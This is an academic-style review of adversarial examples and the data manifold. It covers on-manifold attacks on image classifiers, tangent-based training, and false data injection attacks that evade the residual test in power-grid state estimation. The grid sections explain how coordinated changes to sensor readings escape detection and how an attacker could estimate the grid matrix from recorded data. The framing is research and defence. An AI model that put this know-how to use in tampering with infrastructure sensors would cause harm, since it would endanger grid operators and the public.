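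Some of the improvement may come from training on more clean images. When Yi and colleagues kept the adversarial versions of 75 per cent of the images instead of half, clean accuracy was 82.1 per cent, between the other two results. Choosing half the images at random would show how much the tangent criterion adds, but their CIFAR-10 tests don't include this comparison.

A test on synthetic data gives better evidence for the criterion. Yi and colleagues placed a hemisphere, whose tangent planes are known exactly, in spaces of 100 to 400 dimensions. They trained one network on the adversarial examples with the largest tangent components and another on those with the smallest, using the same number of clean points for each. The network trained on the largest components had higher clean and robust accuracy in all 18 settings. In one setting with 100 dimensions and four classes, it had 95.3 per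 cent clean accuracy and 63.1 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 91.9 and 57.5 per cent for the other network.

The examples TART selects still train the network against movement normal to the manifold, which may be why its robustness didn't suffer. On CIFAR-10, Yi and colleagues measured an average angle of 74 degrees between the perturbation and the tangent space. Even at the smallest angle, 57 degrees, the normal part was 84 per cent of the perturbation's length. They did not measure whether TART changes the direction of the gradient, so we don't know whether it makes tangent attacks harder or easier.

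### Settling the question for large images

The estimated ImageNet manifold is much too coarse to compare with adversarial perturbations. Shamir and colleagues report that their autoencoder's output was on average 38.8 away from the original image, about 260 times the length of a free adversarial perturbation. The mean squared error they give implies a distance of only about 3.9, but even that is 26 times the perturbation. The tangent space at the reconstruction may therefore differ from the one at the image. Some of the movement measured as normal to the manifold may be fine detail that real images contain and the autoencoder can't produce.

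With simulated images, researchers would not have to estimate the manifold's tangent space from data. Mahler and colleagues attacked computer-generated vehicle images in which only two camera angles vary, so a researcher can find the tangent vectors by rendering slightly different views. Rendering the same views at higher resolution would increase the codimension while the manifold stayed two-dimensional. The quantity to measure is how many times larger a successful perturbation must be when it is restricted to the manifold. For a randomly oriented gradient, this ratio should double when the height and width of the images double. A ratio well above the value for a random gradient at every resolution would support the dimpled manifold model, and one well below it would count against the model. But simulated scenes are simpler than photographs, so the result might not carry over.

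Researchers could test the estimated tangent space for photographs on changes known to be real, such as the difference between two successive video frames. Apart from sensor noise, which researchers could average out in a static scene, this difference is a small step along the manifold. If the estimated tangent space contained most of the difference, using it to judge adversarial perturbations would be reasonable. If it contained little, a perturbation's large normal component might only reflect a poor estimate.

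Any such test should also cover several values of k, because the cost depends heavily on it. By Li and colleagues' figures, the cost with 400 principal components is 6.9 to 9.5 for ordinary ImageNet models and 2.6 for adversarially trained ones. With 6,351 components, which preserve 99 per cent of the variation in the images, it is 1.3 to 1.7 for the ordinary models and 1.3 for the adversarially trained ones, so the difference almost disappears.

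## Are on-manifold adversarial examples more than ordinary errors?

An adversarial example that lies on the data manifold and keeps its true label is an input the model could have received in normal use. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele conclude that such examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes any trained model makes on new data from the same source. If they are right, a defender can reduce these errors by ordinary means, such as collecting more training data. Others regard on-manifold examples as a separate weakness that an attacker can exploit even in accurate models and that adversarial training does not address.

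### Whose label counts

Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example by its true label. Let p(y | x̃) be the probability, under the real data distribution, that an input x̃ belongs to class y. An input x̃ made from an image of class y qualifies if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

The definition excludes perturbations that change the true label, such as one that turns a 5 into a 6. Without this condition, accurate classifiers can look fragile. Suppose every input of class A is the number 0 and every input of class B is the number 0.1. An attacker who adds 0.1 to an A turns it into a B, so B is then the correct answer. If that answer counted as an error, no accurate classifier could be robust. Stutz and colleagues raise this objection to a well-known argument by Tsipras and colleagues that robustness and accuracy conflict, because the attacker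 can also change the true label in that argument's toy data set.

### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues built a data set called FONTS to measure distances from a manifold without estimating it. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 Google fonts and applied 112 random transformations to each letter in each font, varying position, shear, size and rotation. This produced 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels. A differentiable program generates every image from its letter, font and six transformation numbers, so the program is a perfect decoder.

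They also used three real data sets: handwritten digits from EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST; small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST; and celebrity faces from CelebA, which the classifier had to label as male or female. For each class in these data sets, they trained a separate VAE-GAN, which combines a variational autoencoder with the discriminator from a GAN to sharpen its output.

They first ran ordinary PGD with an l-infinity limit of 0.3 and measured how far the resulting images lay from the manifold. On FONTS, they kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the transformation that gave the closest image. The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was nearly the full length of the perturbation. On EMNIST, they projected each example onto the space spanned by 50 nearest neighbours, centred on the original image, and found the same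 pattern.

These results show that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but they don't show that the attacks favour normal directions more than random perturbations would. FONTS has six tangent directions at each image once the letter and font are fixed, so the normal component of a random perturbation in 784 dimensions would have about √(778 ÷ 784), or 99.6 per cent, of the perturbation's length. With 50 tangent directions, the figure is still 97 per cent. Stutz and colleagues also point out that their measurement uses the original image, which a detector would not have.

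They then attacked 2,500 test images by changing the codes, using the true generator for FONTS and the VAE-GANs for the other data sets. They could change each number in a code by at most 0.3, and the VAE-GAN codes had ten numbers. Successful examples were much harder to find than with ordinary PGD, and the changes were recognisable. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. On EMNIST these examples lay closer to the estimated manifold than the PGD examples did. On CelebA most of them were not very realistic, because the VAE-GANs reproduced faces poorly.

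### More data, fewer errors

In the main experiment, Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000 and averaged the results of five networks at each size. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack fell together. This relationship was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST. It was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, and they think this is because the VAE-GAN examples were too unlike real errors. The relationship also appeared on CelebA and with several other network designs and attacks.

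By contrast, the success rate of ordinary PGD hardly changed as the test error fell, except on adversarially trained networks. On a plain fully connected network, it stayed near 100 per cent throughout. So more data improved the networks' performance on the manifold but left them about as vulnerable to perturbations that leave it.

Training on the on-manifold examples gave further support. On FONTS it lowered the test error considerably, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, but returned when Stutz and colleagues replaced the VAE-GAN with shifts, shears and rotations chosen to fool the network. Random transformations of the same kind helped less. None of this training changed the networks' resistance to ordinary PGD.

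The benefit depended on keeping the true label. With one VAE-GAN for all classes, they reduced the limit on each code number to 0.1, but some examples still crossed into another class. Training on these examples slightly increased the test error.

More data could lower test error and attack success for different reasons, so their parallel decline does not prove that they measure the same thing. Test error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong, while attack success is the share of correctly classified inputs that have at least one error nearby. A model could therefore make very few errors and still have one close to nearly every input.

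### Rare errors close to every point

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer et al. (2018) studied two classes of points, each on one of two concentric spheres. The manifold is known exactly, and moving a point around its sphere never changes its true label. They showed that a trained model can still have adversarial examples on the spheres.

On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the first coordinate of a random point is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. If the model errs only on a cap at the positive end of the first axis, covering 0.1 per cent of the sphere, the cap's edge is where the first coordinate is about 0.14, or 3.09 standard deviations above zero. Half of all points have a first coordinate above zero, so half lie within about 0.14 of an error, whereas two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

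A cap is the best case for the defender. The isoperimetric inequality for spheres, a theorem in geometry, implies that any other arrangement of errors with the same total area puts at least as many points within a given distance of an error. An attacker who can move 0.14 around the sphere therefore succeeds on about half of the points or more, even though the model is 99.9 per cent accurate. Reducing the error rate to one in a million increases that distance only to about 0.21.

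Here the on-manifold examples are ordinary errors in Stutz and colleagues' sense, and an error rate above zero is enough to explain them. But the error rate predicts the attacker's success poorly, because it measures how much of the surface is misclassified, while the attacker's success depends on how close the misclassified parts are to the starting point.

The gap depends on the dimension of the manifold. On a ten-dimensional sphere, the same calculation with an error rate of 0.1 per cent gives a distance of about 0.9 instead of 0.14. The attacks on FONTS changed a handful of transformation numbers, and the VAE-GAN codes had ten numbers. These low dimensions may be one reason test error and attack success followed each other so closely in those experiments. The manifold of ordinary photographs presumably has many more dimensions. It is not a sphere, so the exact distances do not carry over.

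### The case that on-manifold attacks are neglected

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues, reaches a more worrying conclusion. They compared PGD on the codes of generative models with PGD on pixels. For MNIST and CIFAR-10 the generators were variational autoencoders that also receive the class label, and for ImageNet they used StyleGAN, a more powerful image generator. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

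| Data set | Training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST | against pixel attacks | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| MNIST | against code attacks | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 |
| MNIST | against both | 98.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | against pixel attacks | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | against code attacks | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
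| CIFAR-10 | against both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | against pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet | against code attacks | 78.1 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| ImageNet | against both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Training against pixel attacks gave little protection from code attacks, and training against code attacks gave almost none from pixel attacks. Training against both gave most of the protection that each gave alone. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pixel attack left ordinarily trained models with lower accuracy than the code attack did, so the table does not support the broader claim of Xiao and colleagues that on-manifold attacks are stronger on such models. The two attacks also had different limits, one on pixels and one on codes, so we cannot tell from the figures which type of direction is more dangerous for a given size of change.

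A second attack avoids this problem by limiting the length of the perturbation in pixel space. It perturbs each image only along a chosen set of the principal components of its class. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, attacking along the 500 components with the most variance reduced accuracy to 12 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the 500 with the least variance and 5.3 per cent for all 3,072.

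This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that the gradients of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks point away from the main components. But the 500 components with the least variation are only a small part of the space outside the first 500, and they contain the finest noise, to which a classifier may respond weakly. The gradient could be largest along the 2,072 components between these two groups, which neither restricted attack used. Comparing attacks restricted to the first 500 components with attacks restricted to the remaining 2,572 would better test whether leaving the manifold helps the attacker.

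### Why adversarial training might overlook the manifold

Xiao and colleagues also propose a mechanism, derived for data from two Gaussian clouds. The model learns the centre and spread of each cloud, and its loss rises as an input becomes less likely under the cloud for its true class. Along an axis where the cloud has variance λ, moving a distance d from the centre raises the loss by d²/(2λ). A move of 0.5 therefore raises the loss by 0.125 if λ is 1 and by 12.5 if λ is 0.01. An attacker who can move the input only a fixed distance will move it along the narrow axis, so adversarial training mostly trains the model on movement in that direction.

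The effect on the model is explicit in a simplified version of the problem that they solve. Adversarial training multiplies the variance that the model assigns to an axis by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)),

where L is a penalty on the length of the perturbation. With L = 200, the variance of the wide axis grows by 1 per cent and that of the narrow axis by 87 per cent. When Xiao and colleagues examined adversarially altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found a similar pattern. Ordinary adversarial training was associated with more variation along the narrow directions of the data, and training on code attacks with more along the wide ones.

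This loss measures how unusual an input is for its class, not whether the model mislabels it. Moving a point along the narrow axis can greatly increase the loss without bringing the point closer to the other cloud. The theory is therefore better at explaining which directions an attack on this loss would tend to take than at explaining misclassification.

Some evidence also suggests that adversarial training helps along the main components when the change is small. Xiao and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network along the first 1,000 and the last 1,000 components. Its accuracies were 58.7 and 66.4 per cent, although the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which attack. Both are far above the ordinary network's 12 per cent accuracy when attacked along only the first 500 components.

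Both figures are also below the network's 73.2 per cent accuracy under the unrestricted attack. Unless the restricted attacks allowed larger perturbations, the unrestricted attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

### Different manifolds, different examples

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what each study counts as on-manifold. On MNIST, Xiao and colleagues let the attacker change the latent code by up to 1, while Stutz and colleagues set the limit at 0.3. Both used codes of ten numbers. If the larger limit applied to each number separately, as it does in standard PGD, the total change could have a length of √10, or about 3.2, which is roughly a typical code's distance from the centre of the latent space. The attacker's search region also had about 170,000 times the volume it would have had under a limit of 0.3. The attacker could therefore replace a digit with a very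 different one of the same class, and searching such a large region can find rare errors even in an accurate model.

On CIFAR-10 the limit was only 0.1 for a code of 128 numbers, but the generator was poor. Xiao and colleagues report that even small changes to the code blurred the image. Their tables do not include accuracy on images that the generator encoded and decoded with the code unchanged, so it is unclear how many errors came from reconstruction rather than the attack.

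Training results provide a rough check on the examples. If they are possible photographs with correct labels, adding them to the training set should improve accuracy on real photographs, as it did on FONTS. But accuracy fell from 91.8 to 78.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 67.3 to 45.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On ImageNet, with the better generator, it rose from 74.7 to 78.1 per cent. Training against attacks along the first 100 principal components of CIFAR-10 also gave high accuracy, 96.2 per cent, while training against attacks along the last components brought no improvement.

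This pattern fits the conclusion of Stutz and colleagues better than the idea of a separate weakness. On-manifold examples behave like useful extra data when the approximation of the manifold is good, but many of them are probably off-manifold images produced by the generator when it is poor. The drop in accuracy is not conclusive, since training against strong attacks can also use up a network's capacity or make it fit the generator's quirks.

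The studies agree that resistance to pixel attacks is a poor predictor of resistance to code attacks, and vice versa, so a robustness test that uses only pixel attacks can miss errors that are easy to find with a code attack.

### Splitting the risk in two

If normal and tangential attacks expose different faults, it would be convenient to test for each and add the results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, proved how far this works. Consider four quantities for a classifier of two classes:

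- R_std, the ordinary error rate.
- R_adv(ε), the share of inputs with an error within distance ε in any direction.
- R_nor(ε), the share with an error within ε in a direction normal to the manifold.
- R_in(ε), the share for which some point on the manifold within ε gets a label other than that of the original input.

For small enough ε,

R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_nor(ε) + R_in(2ε) + N(ε).

N(ε) is the share of inputs that have no normal error themselves and no wrongly labelled point within 2ε on the manifold, but do have a neighbour within 2ε with a normal error. If R_nor(ε) is zero, N(ε) disappears too, and

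R_adv(ε) ≤ R_std + R_in(2ε).

To prove this, suppose an attacker moves x by less than ε to a misclassified point x′. Let x″ be the point on the manifold closest to x′. Then x″ is no further from x′ than x is, so it lies within 2ε of x. If the classifier gives x″ a label other than that of x, the error counts towards the tangential risk. If it labels x″ correctly, then x′ is an error in a normal direction from x″.

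The theorem requires a smooth manifold of finite extent without an edge. It also requires ε to be small enough that every point within ε of the manifold has a single closest point on it. For a circle of radius 1, ε must be below 1, because the centre is equally far from every point of the circle. The classifier's score must vary continuously, and every point of the decision boundary must have points of both predicted classes arbitrarily close to it.

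N(ε) can account for almost all the risk. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which the data lie on a line of length 1 and all belong to one class. The decision boundary runs far above the line except at n narrow dips. With ε = 0.1 and n = 20, each dip is 0.0025 wide and comes down to 0.05 above the line, and the gaps between dips are about 0.045 wide. Only the points directly below a dip have a normal error, and these make up 5 per cent of the line. No point has a tangential error. But a point in the middle of a gap can reach an error by moving 0.023 sideways and just over 0.05 up, a distance of about 0.055. All points are therefore at risk, although separate normal and tangential tests would flag only 5 per cent of them.

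Adding the two results is therefore safe only when the normal test finds nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest training a classifier against normal perturbations alone, which would leave only ordinary errors and errors along the manifold. They tried this on toy data in two and three dimensions, where the normal directions are known. The normal risk fell close to zero in most tests, and the bound held.

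Their tests are weaker evidence about genuine adversarial examples, because R_in does not require the true label to stay the same. One data set was a circle with the left half in one class and the right half in the other. At a distance of 0.2, even a perfect classifier would have a tangential risk of about 12.7 per cent (4 × 0.2 ÷ 2π), because that share of the points lies within 0.2 of the other class. The measured risk was 13.3 per cent, so nearly all of it came from moves that changed the true label, which Stutz and colleagues would not count.

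### Do errors on the manifold transfer?

Another way to approach the question is to test whether on-manifold examples transfer between models. If the examples come from gaps in the training data, models trained on similar data should share some of them, whereas examples that come from one network's quirks should seldom fool another.

Stutz and colleagues tested this with examples made on a separate network. Attack success fell sharply for both on-manifold and ordinary adversarial examples. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, some success rates fell from 80 per cent or more to 10 per cent or less. Many of the on-manifold examples were therefore specific to one network. They could still be ordinary errors, since two networks can make different mistakes on the same test set. The remaining transfer success also tended to fall as test error fell.

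In September 2026 Liu and colleagues attributed the better transfer of their attacks to staying close to the manifold. Their method, MABT, uses approximate projections onto the manifold, which they call "anchors". It also learns a starting perturbation that works on average across slightly varied copies of the substitute model. They made examples from 5,000 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50. Across 16 combinations of existing attacks, the average success rate on other models rose from 22.5 to 39.3 per cent.

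The table separates the two parts of the method by giving average transfer success, in per cent, for PGD alone and for PGD combined with AWT, which adjusts the substitute model's weights.

| Additions | PGD | PGD with AWT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 18.2 |
| Learned start only | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Anchor only | 20.2 | 22.8 |
| Both | 28.6 | 27.2 |

The anchor alone, which in these tests was just resizing the image, added about 5 percentage points. Resizing discards fine detail, as does reducing the number of brightness levels, so the attacker has to find a perturbation that works without that detail. Such a perturbation may transfer better because it depends less on how one network processes fine detail, an explanation that holds wherever the manifold lies. Random resizing was an established way to improve transfer before anyone described it as anchoring.

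Anchors based on diffusion models provide somewhat better evidence. Some raised success by 4 to 5 points more than resizing did, though they took more computation. Diffusion models represent natural images much more closely than resizing does, but they also remove fine noise. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues measured how far the attacks shifted the target models' internal features, not how far the images were from a manifold. A useful control would be a filter that removes as much fine detail as the diffusion model but makes the image less natural. If it improved transfer just as much, the manifold would explain little of the improvement.

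### An experiment that could decide

If on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, two networks with the same test error should be about equally vulnerable on the manifold, however they reached that error. Researchers could test this on generated images such as those in FONTS, where the manifold and the true label are known.

1. Train one network in the ordinary way on a large data set, and another on fewer images with on-manifold adversarial training. Adjust the amount of data until their test errors match.
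2. Attack both through the true generator, with the same limit on the code, and compare the success rates.
3. Around each image where the attack succeeds, draw 10,000 random codes within the limit and count how many the network misclassifies.
4. Repeat the test with generators that have more adjustable parameters, for example 6, 20 and 100.

If the second network resisted the attack much better than the first at the same test error, then test error would not measure on-manifold robustness. If the attack succeeded equally often on both networks, that would support Stutz and colleagues.

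If a few per cent of the random codes drawn around an image led to errors, the attacker would have found a weakness that normal use would soon reveal. If none of the 10,000 did, errors would probably fill less than 0.03 per cent of the neighbourhood, which would fit the tiny "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues imagined.

Varying the number of parameters matters because, as with the spheres, even ordinary errors become easier to reach as the manifold gains dimensions. A high success rate with 100 parameters would therefore not by itself indicate a separate weakness. The comparison between networks with matched test errors avoids this problem because the geometry is the same for both.

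For photographs, the researchers would have to use an estimated manifold, so they would need further controls. They should have the images labeled by people who do not know how they were made, and exclude any image whose label has changed. They should not count errors that the network already makes on the generator's unaltered reconstructions as successes for the attack. Repeating the attack with a different type of generator would show whether the errors are specific to one generator's version of the photographs.

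## Can a perturbation be both sparse and tangent to the data?

A tangent direction describes how real data vary, and real data rarely vary in one coordinate at a time. Making a handwritten digit thicker, for example, changes dozens of pixels together. An attacker therefore usually cannot stay on the data manifold while leaving most of the input unchanged. Power-grid engineers have studied one exception in detail because it allows undetectable tampering with their sensors.

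### Counting the zeros

Suppose the input has n coordinates and the tangent space has k dimensions. If the columns of U span the tangent space, as before, every tangent vector is Uc for some list c of k numbers. The perturbation Uc leaves coordinate i unchanged if uᵢ · c = 0, where uᵢ is row i of U. Each coordinate the attacker wants to leave unchanged therefore adds one linear equation that c must satisfy.

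A set of k − 1 such equations in k unknowns always has a nonzero solution, so the attacker can leave any k − 1 coordinates unchanged. One more equation usually rules out every solution except c = 0, which is no perturbation at all. This happens whenever the k rows involved are linearly independent. Call the subspace generic if every set of k rows is independent, as is true of a randomly oriented subspace with probability one. No nonzero vector in a generic subspace has more than k − 1 zeros, so

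‖Uc‖₀ ≥ n − k + 1.

In three dimensions, the plane x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0 contains vectors with two nonzero entries, such as (1, −1, 0), but none with only one. In the 784-dimensional MNIST space, every nonzero vector in a generic ten-dimensional tangent space changes at least 775 pixels. With 50 dimensions, the minimum is still 735.

### Partly tangent changes

An attacker might settle for a sparse perturbation that is mostly tangent. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the tangent space. If the attacker changes only coordinate i, by 1, the tangent part of the change has squared length Pᵢᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of P. The diagonal entries add up to k, the dimension of the tangent space, so their average over the n coordinates is k/n. For k = 10 and n = 784, a one-pixel change has on average only 1.3 per cent of its squared length in the tangent space. A change of length 1 with this average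 tangent part ends 0.994 away from a flat manifold.

Changing several coordinates together can raise this share. For a change confined to s coordinates, the largest possible share is the largest eigenvalue of the s-by-s block of P for those coordinates. The block's eigenvalues are nonnegative and sum to its trace, so the share cannot exceed the trace. If the block's diagonal entries average k/n, this limit is sk/n. A change to ten pixels can then have at most 12.8 per cent of its squared length in the tangent space, and an attacker must change at least 40 pixels to reach half.

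These figures are upper limits, which the attacker reaches only if the coordinates vary in exact proportion to each other in the data. If the changes have random signs, the average share stays at k/n however many coordinates the attacker alters. Sparse attacks such as CornerSearch choose pixels for their effect on the classifier, so there is no particular reason to expect their perturbations to come near the limit.

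### Where real data depart from the count

Real tangent spaces are not generic. The nearly constant border pixels of MNIST images have rows in U close to zero, so tangent vectors leave them nearly unchanged without using any degrees of freedom. If 300 of the 784 pixels were constant and the rest behaved generically, the minimum number of changed pixels for k = 10 would fall from 775 to 475.

Independent features make a larger difference. If a column of a table varies independently of all the others, changing it alone is an entirely tangent move, and its diagonal entry in P is 1. The earlier credit record has three coordinates and two dimensions of consistent variation, so the generic minimum is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 changed coordinates. But if an applicant has no debts, the debt-to-income ratio is zero at any income, so changing the income alone keeps the record consistent.

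Local structure also helps the attacker. Suppose an image consists of 49 blocks of 16 pixels, and each block varies independently in two dimensions. The tangent space then has 98 dimensions, and in a generic space of that dimension a perturbation must change at least 687 pixels. But an attacker who changes a single block needs to change only 16 − 2 + 1 = 15. Photographs have some of this structure, since an object can move without altering the far side of the scene, but changes in lighting or camera position affect distant pixels together.

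### Sensor readings and the residual test

The operators of a power grid estimate its state from sensor readings. The state x lists the voltage phase angles at the grid's buses, which are the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The readings z record the power flowing along lines and entering the grid at buses. Ozay, Esnaola and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Attack Construction and State Estimation in the Smart Grid*, use the standard linear model

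z = Hx + noise,

where the matrix H depends on the grid's layout and electrical properties. An attacker here misleads an estimator instead of a classifier, but the geometry is the same. Without noise, all consistent sets of readings lie on a flat surface, the column space of H, so the tangent space is the same everywhere and a tangent step has no curvature error.

If all sensors are equally noisy, the operator's least-squares estimate is x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz. The residual is the part of the readings that this estimate leaves unexplained,

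r = z − Hx̂ = (I − P)z, with P = H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ.

The operator raises an alarm if ‖r‖² exceeds a threshold. This test measures the distance from a flat manifold, and P is the same projection that an attacker applies to the gradient to keep a perturbation tangent to the data.

Now add a change of the form Hc to the readings. Since PH = H, the new residual is

(I − P)(z + Hc) = r + Hc − Hc = r.

Liu, Ning and Reiter pointed out in 2009 that the residual does not change, whatever the noise, the threshold or the size of c, while the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. *Subspace Methods for Data Attack on State Estimation* (Kim, Tong and Thomas, 2014) defines an unobservable change as one that turns the readings into those of another possible state, and notes that only nonzero changes in the column space of H qualify.

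In a small example with two state variables and four readings, H has the rows (1, 0), (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The true state is (3, 1), and the readings include noise.

| Change to the readings | Readings | Estimated state | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3.1, 1.9, 1.0, 0.9) | (3, 1) | 0.03 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | (5.1, 1.9, 1.0, 0.9) | (4.2, 1.4) | 2.03 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | (5.1, 3.9, 1.0, 0.9) | (5, 1) | 0.03 |

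Altering one reading raises the squared residual almost seventyfold, while altering two in a coordinated way leaves it unchanged and shifts the estimate further. For a generic H, the minimum would be 4 − 2 + 1 = 3 altered readings. Two suffice here because the last two rows of H are identical, so the single condition c₂ = 0 leaves both of the corresponding readings unchanged.

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that an undetectable change exists whenever the attacker controls N − D + 1 of the N readings, where D is the number of state variables. This is the generic count again, and for any particular H it is only an upper limit on what the attacker needs. In a standard test grid with 118 buses and 304 readings, it comes to 187. But the real minimum can be far lower, because 97.6 per cent of the entries of that grid's H are zero, according to a table in the paper by Ozay and colleagues. (The text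 calls the figures shares of nonzero entries, but they rise as the matrices become sparser.)

The zeros occur because the flow along a line depends only on the angles at its two ends. Suppose every line and every bus has one meter, and one bus connects to the grid by a single line. Shifting that bus's angle affects only the meter on the line and the meters at the two buses the line joins, so a perturbation that matches the shift needs to change only three readings, however large the grid is.

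### The security index

The security index of reading j is the smallest number of readings that an undetectable change must alter if it alters reading j:

αⱼ = the minimum of ‖Hc‖₀ over all c for which (Hc)ⱼ = 1.

Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson introduced the security index in 2010 to help operators, who can seldom afford to protect every sensor. A reading has a low index if an attacker could falsify it with little access.

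In the four-reading example, the indices are 2, 2, 3 and 3. If the operator protects reading 1 by encrypting it, c₁ must be zero, and every remaining undetectable change alters three readings. Protecting reading 3 instead leaves the two-reading change available. Protecting readings 1 and 3 forces c₁ and c₂ to zero, so no undetectable change is left. Protecting readings 3 and 4 achieves no more than protecting one of them.

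In general, undetectable changes are impossible exactly when the protected readings alone determine the state. The operator therefore needs to protect at least as many readings as there are state variables, which is expensive on a large grid. With a smaller budget, the operator can use the indices to see where protection is most urgent.

*Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* (Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with five readings and three state variables, where the readings' security indices are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2. Operators traditionally look for weak points in the matrix P, which they call the hat matrix. Its diagonal entries here are 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 1 and 0.6. The entry of 1 shows that a change to the fourth reading alone is entirely tangent. The first and fifth entries only equal the average, k/n = 3/5, yet a change to both readings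 together can also be entirely tangent. The diagonal entries can't reveal this, because it depends on how the two readings vary together.

Hendrickx and colleagues prove that computing the index is NP-hard, even for matrices H that come from power grids. But they found a fast, exact method for grids where every line flow and every bus has a meter. In that case, an attacker can do no better than to divide the grid into two parts and shift all the angles in one part by the same amount. Flows within each part depend on differences between angles, so they stay the same. The only readings that change are those on the lines between the parts and at the buses where those lines end. The index is then the smallest number of readings that such a division can change. Finding it is a version of the minimum cut problem, for which efficient algorithms exist.

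On an ordinary computer, this method found all the indices of the 118-bus grid in 0.18 seconds and those of a Polish grid with 2,383 buses in 29 seconds. When the 118-bus grid had only about half its meters, the method took 0.17 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for a general optimisation method, but it was no longer exact and gave too high an index for some readings. Such errors make a reading look harder to falsify than it is, so the results for partly metered grids are only upper limits.

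Zhao, Goldsmith and Poor (2016), in *Minimum Sparsity of Unobservable Power Network Attacks*, studied attackers who alter a power grid's actual generation and loads while secure sensors at some buses measure the phase angles. The smallest number of buses such an attacker can alter without affecting any sensor is κ + 1, where κ is roughly the smallest number of buses whose removal would cut part of the grid off from the sensors, adjusted for buses the attacker can't alter. The result holds with probability one, that is, for all but coincidental values of the lines' electrical properties.

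The counting argument explains the formula. Suppose a region of five buses connects to the rest of the grid only through two others. Shifting the five angles affects the power balance at all seven buses. Five free numbers can satisfy four equations, so the attacker can keep four of the balances unchanged and has to alter the other 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The generic minimum therefore applies within the region, regardless of the size of the rest of the grid. In tests on grids of 30 to 3,012 buses, Zhao and colleagues found that adding well-placed sensors quickly reduced the greatest potential impact of these sparsest attacks.

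### When the attacker does not know H

Keeping H secret may not stop an attacker, because the undetectable changes depend only on the column space of H, and an attacker can estimate that space from recorded readings, which lie close to it. In simulations of grids with 14 and 118 buses, Kim and colleagues found that an attacker with only 1,000 past sets of readings caused almost the same errors in the state estimate as one who knew H. On the larger grid, readings from about 2 per cent of the sensors were enough to plan a change confined to one small area.

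Estimating a tangent space is much easier here than for images. Because the surface is flat, every past reading helps to estimate the same space, and there is no need to search for close neighbours. The simulated sensors also had little noise, about 0.5 per cent of the signal. Kim and colleagues conclude that defenders should use encryption and access controls to limit which readings attackers can see, as well as preventing them from altering readings.

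### Detectors that look along the surface

The residual test ignores where on the surface the readings lie. A tangent change can move them to a state that the grid never reaches in practice, such as heavy demand in the middle of the night, and a detector trained on past readings might flag the change. Ozay, Esnaola and colleagues (2015) make this argument in *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid* and report that learned detectors outperformed the residual test on grids of 9, 57 and 118 buses. On the 57-bus grid, a form of logistic regression was more than 90 per cent accurate and caught more than 90 per cent of altered readings, however many readings the attacker changed.

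The experiment favoured the detectors, though, because they trained on labelled examples of attacks and the random changes were very large, with the same mean and variance as the readings. The performance of another learned detector, a support vector machine, shifted abruptly near N − D + 1 altered readings, the point at which the residual test could no longer detect the simulated attacks.

Ozay and colleagues argue that altering a reading increases its distance from a normal one by the full length of the change. This is true only if the change points away from the normal reading. In their own counterexample, the normal readings are 2 and 4, and an attacker lowers readings of 3 and 5 by 1. The altered readings are then also 2 and 4, so no detector that sees only these values can distinguish them from the normal ones.

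### Disruption against detection

A detector can do no better than a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the readings are with and without an attack. No other test catches more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2022), in *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints*, assume that the operator runs this test and that the attacker adds random changes with an average of zero. They study the attack that minimises

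I(X; Y) + λ · D(Q‖P₀),

where Q and P₀ are the distributions of the readings with and without the attack. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much the altered readings Y still reveal about the state X, so a low value means a disruptive attack. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(Q‖P₀) is the average of log(Q/P₀) over altered readings. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A larger λ gives more weight to stealth.

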